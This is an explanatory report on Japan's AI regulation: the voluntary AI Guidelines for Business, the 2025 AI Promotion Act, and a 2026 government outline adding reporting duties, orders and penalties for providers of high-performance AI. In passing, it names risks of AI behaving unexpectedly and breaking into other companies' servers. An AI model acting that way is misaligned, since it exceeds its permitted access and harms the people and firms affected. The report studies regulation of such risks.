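Taira's best answer came in June 2026, when he argued that if only Western countries tighten their rules while others carry on without limits, the result is imbalance rather than safety. This is a serious objection to restricting only domestic developers. It has less force against the kind of law his advisers drafted, provided that the law covers any frontier model offered in Japan, wherever the developer is based. Few of those developers are Japanese, and Taira said in the same speech that Japan's strengths lie in robotics and specialised applications. Foreign companies might respond by releasing products later in Japan or investing less there, which would be a serious drawback for a country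 that wants to be AI-friendly.

However, the fourth step of the white paper's argument weakens objections based on that drawback. If safety and competitiveness support each other, a well-designed safety duty should do little harm to competitiveness. One member of the expert panels said at the February 2025 meeting that innovation and regulation do not necessarily conflict. Where they do, the member added, the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights can outweigh innovation in the short term.

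## Have voluntary rules worked, and why is Japan now drafting binding ones?

Nobody knows whether the Guidelines have worked. There appears to be no survey of how many companies follow them and no study of whether they change how companies behave. The government is drafting binding duties for other reasons. It believes the most capable AI systems create dangers that existing laws do not cover, and it found that some companies would not cooperate with its investigations when refusing carried no penalty.

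### Who uses the Guidelines?

A company is aware of the Guidelines if the staff who deal with AI know they exist. It has adopted them if it follows their recommendations, such as naming a responsible person. They have had an effect only if the company would otherwise have acted differently. A bank that already had a risk officer and kept logs could truthfully report that it follows the Guidelines even if they had changed nothing there.

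There are no reliable figures for how many companies know or follow the guidelines, and there is no evidence of what effect they have had. Public comments on the 2024 draft show that it attracted attention, but not what share of companies know the final text. The best sign of adoption, though indirect, is that the financial industry's safety standards now include some of the guidelines' content.

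The closest large survey measures AI use. In July 2025 InfoCom Research asked 96,156 workers across Japan whether their workplaces had introduced generative AI. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office used the results in October 2026. The share answering yes was 46.8% in information and communications, 38.5% in finance, 30.5% in manufacturing and 8.9% in health and social care. These figures include workplaces that were only running trials or that left the choice to individual staff. They show where the Guidelines could apply in 2025, but not whether people in those workplaces had read them.

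The gap exists partly because the Guidelines don't require companies to report their results to the ministries. The ministries could still commission a survey of a random sample of companies after each revision, asking about particular practices instead of general support for the principles. This would mostly measure adoption. To measure the Guidelines' effect, researchers would also need to know what similar companies did without them, which is difficult because the same text applies to everyone.

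A separate government working group is choosing indicators for the national AI plan and should finish by March 2027. The examples in 日本時事新聞 cover investment and how far AI changes the way organisations work, not compliance with the Guidelines. Japan still lacks the evidence that Hirano called for in March 2024.

### What the AI Promotion Act added

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives two reasons for the Act: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about the technology. The Act created a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, led by the prime minister, and required a national AI plan.

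Most of the Act concerns promotion and planning. In *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, the law firm White & Case lists planned spending of more than 387.3 billion yen on a model for robots and other physical AI, and 1.1 billion yen on AI governance.

日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) sets out the two articles that matter most to companies. Article 7 requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with national and local government measures. Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI development and use, and analyses cases in which improper purposes or methods have harmed people's rights or interests. It can then give guidance, advice or information, or take other necessary measures. Neither article carries a penalty, so if a developer refuses to tell officials how its model helped a fraudster, they cannot fine it, even though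 it should cooperate.

In December 2024, the expert panels behind the Act called for a law that would let the government seek information from companies in Japan and abroad, according to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). The resulting Act lets the government request cooperation but gives it no way to enforce the request.

In the summary of their interim report, the AI戦略会議 and AI制度研究会 panels recommended that the government take these steps and then keep studying the system to deal with future risks. The government is now using the Act's review clause.

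The Act also required the government to prepare a guideline in line with international norms, which it did in December 2025. According to *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, the guideline starts with principles for everyone involved in AI, then lists measures for particular groups, including overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan. It does not define "appropriateness" or set mandatory standards, and it encourages each organisation to take voluntary measures that suit its role.

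Japan therefore has two official sets of voluntary guidance. The December guideline has a basis in statute, while the Guidelines give companies much more practical detail.

| Text | Where it comes from | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guidelines for Business | METI and MIC, April 2024, revised since | No penalty |
| AI Promotion Act | The Diet, May 2025 | The government can investigate, guide and advise, but not punish |
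| Guideline under the Act | The government, December 2025 | No penalty |
| Planned amendment to the Act | Government outline, November 2026 | A recommendation, then an order, then a penalty |

### Does the mix suit Japan?

Kyoko Yoshinaga, who had defended the draft Guidelines as soft law in 2024, argued in November 2025 that a mix of soft and hard law suits Japan's legal culture. Her argument is plausible for large Japanese companies that depend on good relations with ministries. It is also consistent with binding rules for a few powerful systems, which would shift the mix towards hard law without abandoning soft law.

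Some of the strongest evidence against relying on cooperation comes from the government's own review. On 18 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group circulated an outline of its conclusions. According to 日本時事新聞, the group wrote that the government had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. It did not identify the companies or the investigations.

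Without those details it is hard to tell how serious the problem is. If the companies were foreign, Yoshinaga's point about Japanese legal culture could still be right, but that culture would offer little protection against foreign developers. If they were Japanese, the point would be weaker. Refusing to answer officials is also different from ignoring the Guidelines, since a company could test its model carefully and still decline to describe the tests.

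Members of the working group had already criticised the Act at their first meeting, on 28 October. The minutes do not attribute remarks, but 日本時事新聞 summarises several. One member said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another pointed out that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been harmed. It is therefore doubtful whether the government can use it to demand a report when harm is only likely. There was also a gap in the sector laws, which mostly govern how people use AI and do not cover the development and testing of models.

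These objections are stronger than the general complaint that soft law can't be enforced. A ministry that learns about a dangerous model only after someone has been hurt cannot prevent the first injury, even if the company cooperates afterwards.

Other members did not want an AI law to take on every risk that privacy law or sector laws could handle. They warned that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether the rules covered them. Some also feared that if Japan could not enforce the rules abroad, the burden would fall mostly on domestic companies.

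### The autumn 2026 review

On 22 October the government held the first meeting of a council on AI and digital reform, chaired by the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara. 日本時事新聞 lists a review of the AI Promotion Act among the council's five draft topics. The working group began six days later. Its task was to consider how the law should respond if high-performance AI endangered lives, either because people misused it or because it behaved unexpectedly.

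The group has seven members under Professor Shishido of the University of Tokyo. They include the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Three others, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, co-wrote the February 2024 paper on frontier models for Taira's team. Their membership helps explain why several ideas from the 2024 draft law returned, though the group also had newer reasons to consider them.

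At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials proposed dividing the field by the performance of the AI and the type of risk:

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI above a set level of performance** | Strong need for binding law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| **Other AI** | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

By 18 November the specified risks had become clearer: cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. The new duties would not cover biased job assessments produced by a powerful model, which would fall in the top right of the table. A weak model used in a minor hacking attempt would fall in the bottom left.

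The officials also distinguished companies that provide AI as a service from the people who use it. They prioritized binding duties for providers because existing laws did little to cover providers. Criminal law and sector laws, supported by soft law, could deal with much of what users do.

### How the duties and penalties would work

From the working group's outline and the news reports that followed, the proposed system has five steps:

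1. A provider of high-performance AI takes measures to keep the specified risks under control.
2. It reports serious harm to the government, which can also demand information.
3. If the government finds the measures inadequate, it recommends improvements.
4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, the government issues an order.
5. If the provider disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

A provider that broke its reporting duties could also face penalties. The working group called these "indirect" because they would not apply directly to developing or using AI, or to failing to take safety measures.

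Suppose a provider releases a model without testing whether it will help someone attack a power company. Under the outline, the missing test alone would not lead to a fine. If the government found out and told the provider to run the test, the provider could still avoid punishment by running it. It would face punishment if it refused to supply information or disobeyed an order.

This closely fits the problem with Article 16, because refusing to answer would have consequences. It also avoids punishing companies for honest disagreements about what counts as adequate safety. But a careless provider could wait until officials notice a problem, so much depends on how early they can find one. The outline would expand AISI's role but left the extent undecided. At the first meeting, members had raised emergency orders and direct penalties as possibilities where public safety was at stake, but the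 group chose not to recommend direct penalties.

The working group did not set the performance threshold. Officials gave it two foreign examples based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU presumes that general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 calculations pose systemic risk, while California and other American states use 10^26 in their frontier rules. A member objected that the computing power needed would fall over time, and said Japan should also measure what models can do. Measuring capabilities would be a better guide to danger, but the government would need reliable tests, and someone to run them, before it knew which models to regulate.

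Foreign services would come under the law if enough people in Japan used them, but the group did not say how many is enough. An order will probably be easier to enforce against a company with an office and customers in Japan than against one with neither. Members also raised the problem of open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) whose developers are unknown, since there may be no company to receive an order.

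The group thought that when a company builds another firm's model into its own product, the original provider should take the safety measures. It doubted that the same duties should apply automatically to everyone further down the chain. It also suggested excluding specialised services that pose little risk by design.

### What the companies asked for

Six companies spoke to the group on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office withheld Sakana AI's and OpenAI Japan's papers. 日本時事新聞 describes the positions of three of the others.

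Anthropic Japan went furthest in supporting regulation. It said voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient" and backed clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It proposed binding requirements to report serious incidents and to publish or submit risk reports every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one model evaluation and one report, and asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards the new legal duty.

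Google asked the government to avoid rigid rules and any duties before release. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for cyber incidents and to cover mainly cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every company, regardless of its size, its country of origin or whether its models were open-weight.

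SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model company, was mainly worried about fairness and confidentiality. It wanted reports limited to what the government needed, with protection for trade secrets. It also warned that domestic companies would be unfairly burdened if the rules did not cover services supplied from abroad.

All three have commercial reasons for their positions. Anthropic would benefit from reports it could reuse across countries, Google from fewer checks before release, and SB Intuitions from equal treatment of its foreign rivals. Anthropic's statement still carries some weight because the company accepted duties that would apply to its own models.

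The outline made concessions to each of them. The group promised to seek consistency with foreign rules, avoid duplicate reporting, protect trade secrets and cover foreign services. It did not fully accept Google's focus on harm that had already happened, and wanted the government to be able to gather information quickly when serious harm was likely, too.

### From outline to bill

On 27 November the government presented an outline of the amending bill (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). Providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and Jiji thought the drafters had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A longer version of the report (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, 2026) says the bill would also create a duty to report serious incidents and a power to punish companies that disobey orders. The government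 intends to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet.

According to *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of a Kyodo report, the safety measures would require providers to make their AI refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to stop it from breaking into other companies' servers unexpectedly. The penalties would not apply to users of AI. The government has not yet settled the detailed criteria for which providers the law would cover.

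The size of the penalties is uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, gives a maximum fine of 100 million yen and a maximum prison term of one year, but the Jiji reports and the summary of Kyodo's report contain no amounts. The article also mentions on-site inspections, the public naming of companies that do not comply, and a plan to submit the bill in the 2027 ordinary session. A fine of that size would be small for the largest AI companies, and the threat of being named might worry them more.

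Even if the Diet passes the bill, most AI in Japan will stay under the present arrangements. A regional bank with a chatbot, for example, would still follow the Guidelines. The working group wrote that it would be inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and that Japan had no need to change its basic policy of promoting both. The government is also still writing new soft law. *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, a Japan Today article, describes draft rules, not legally binding, that ask generative AI companies to disclose how they collect training data.
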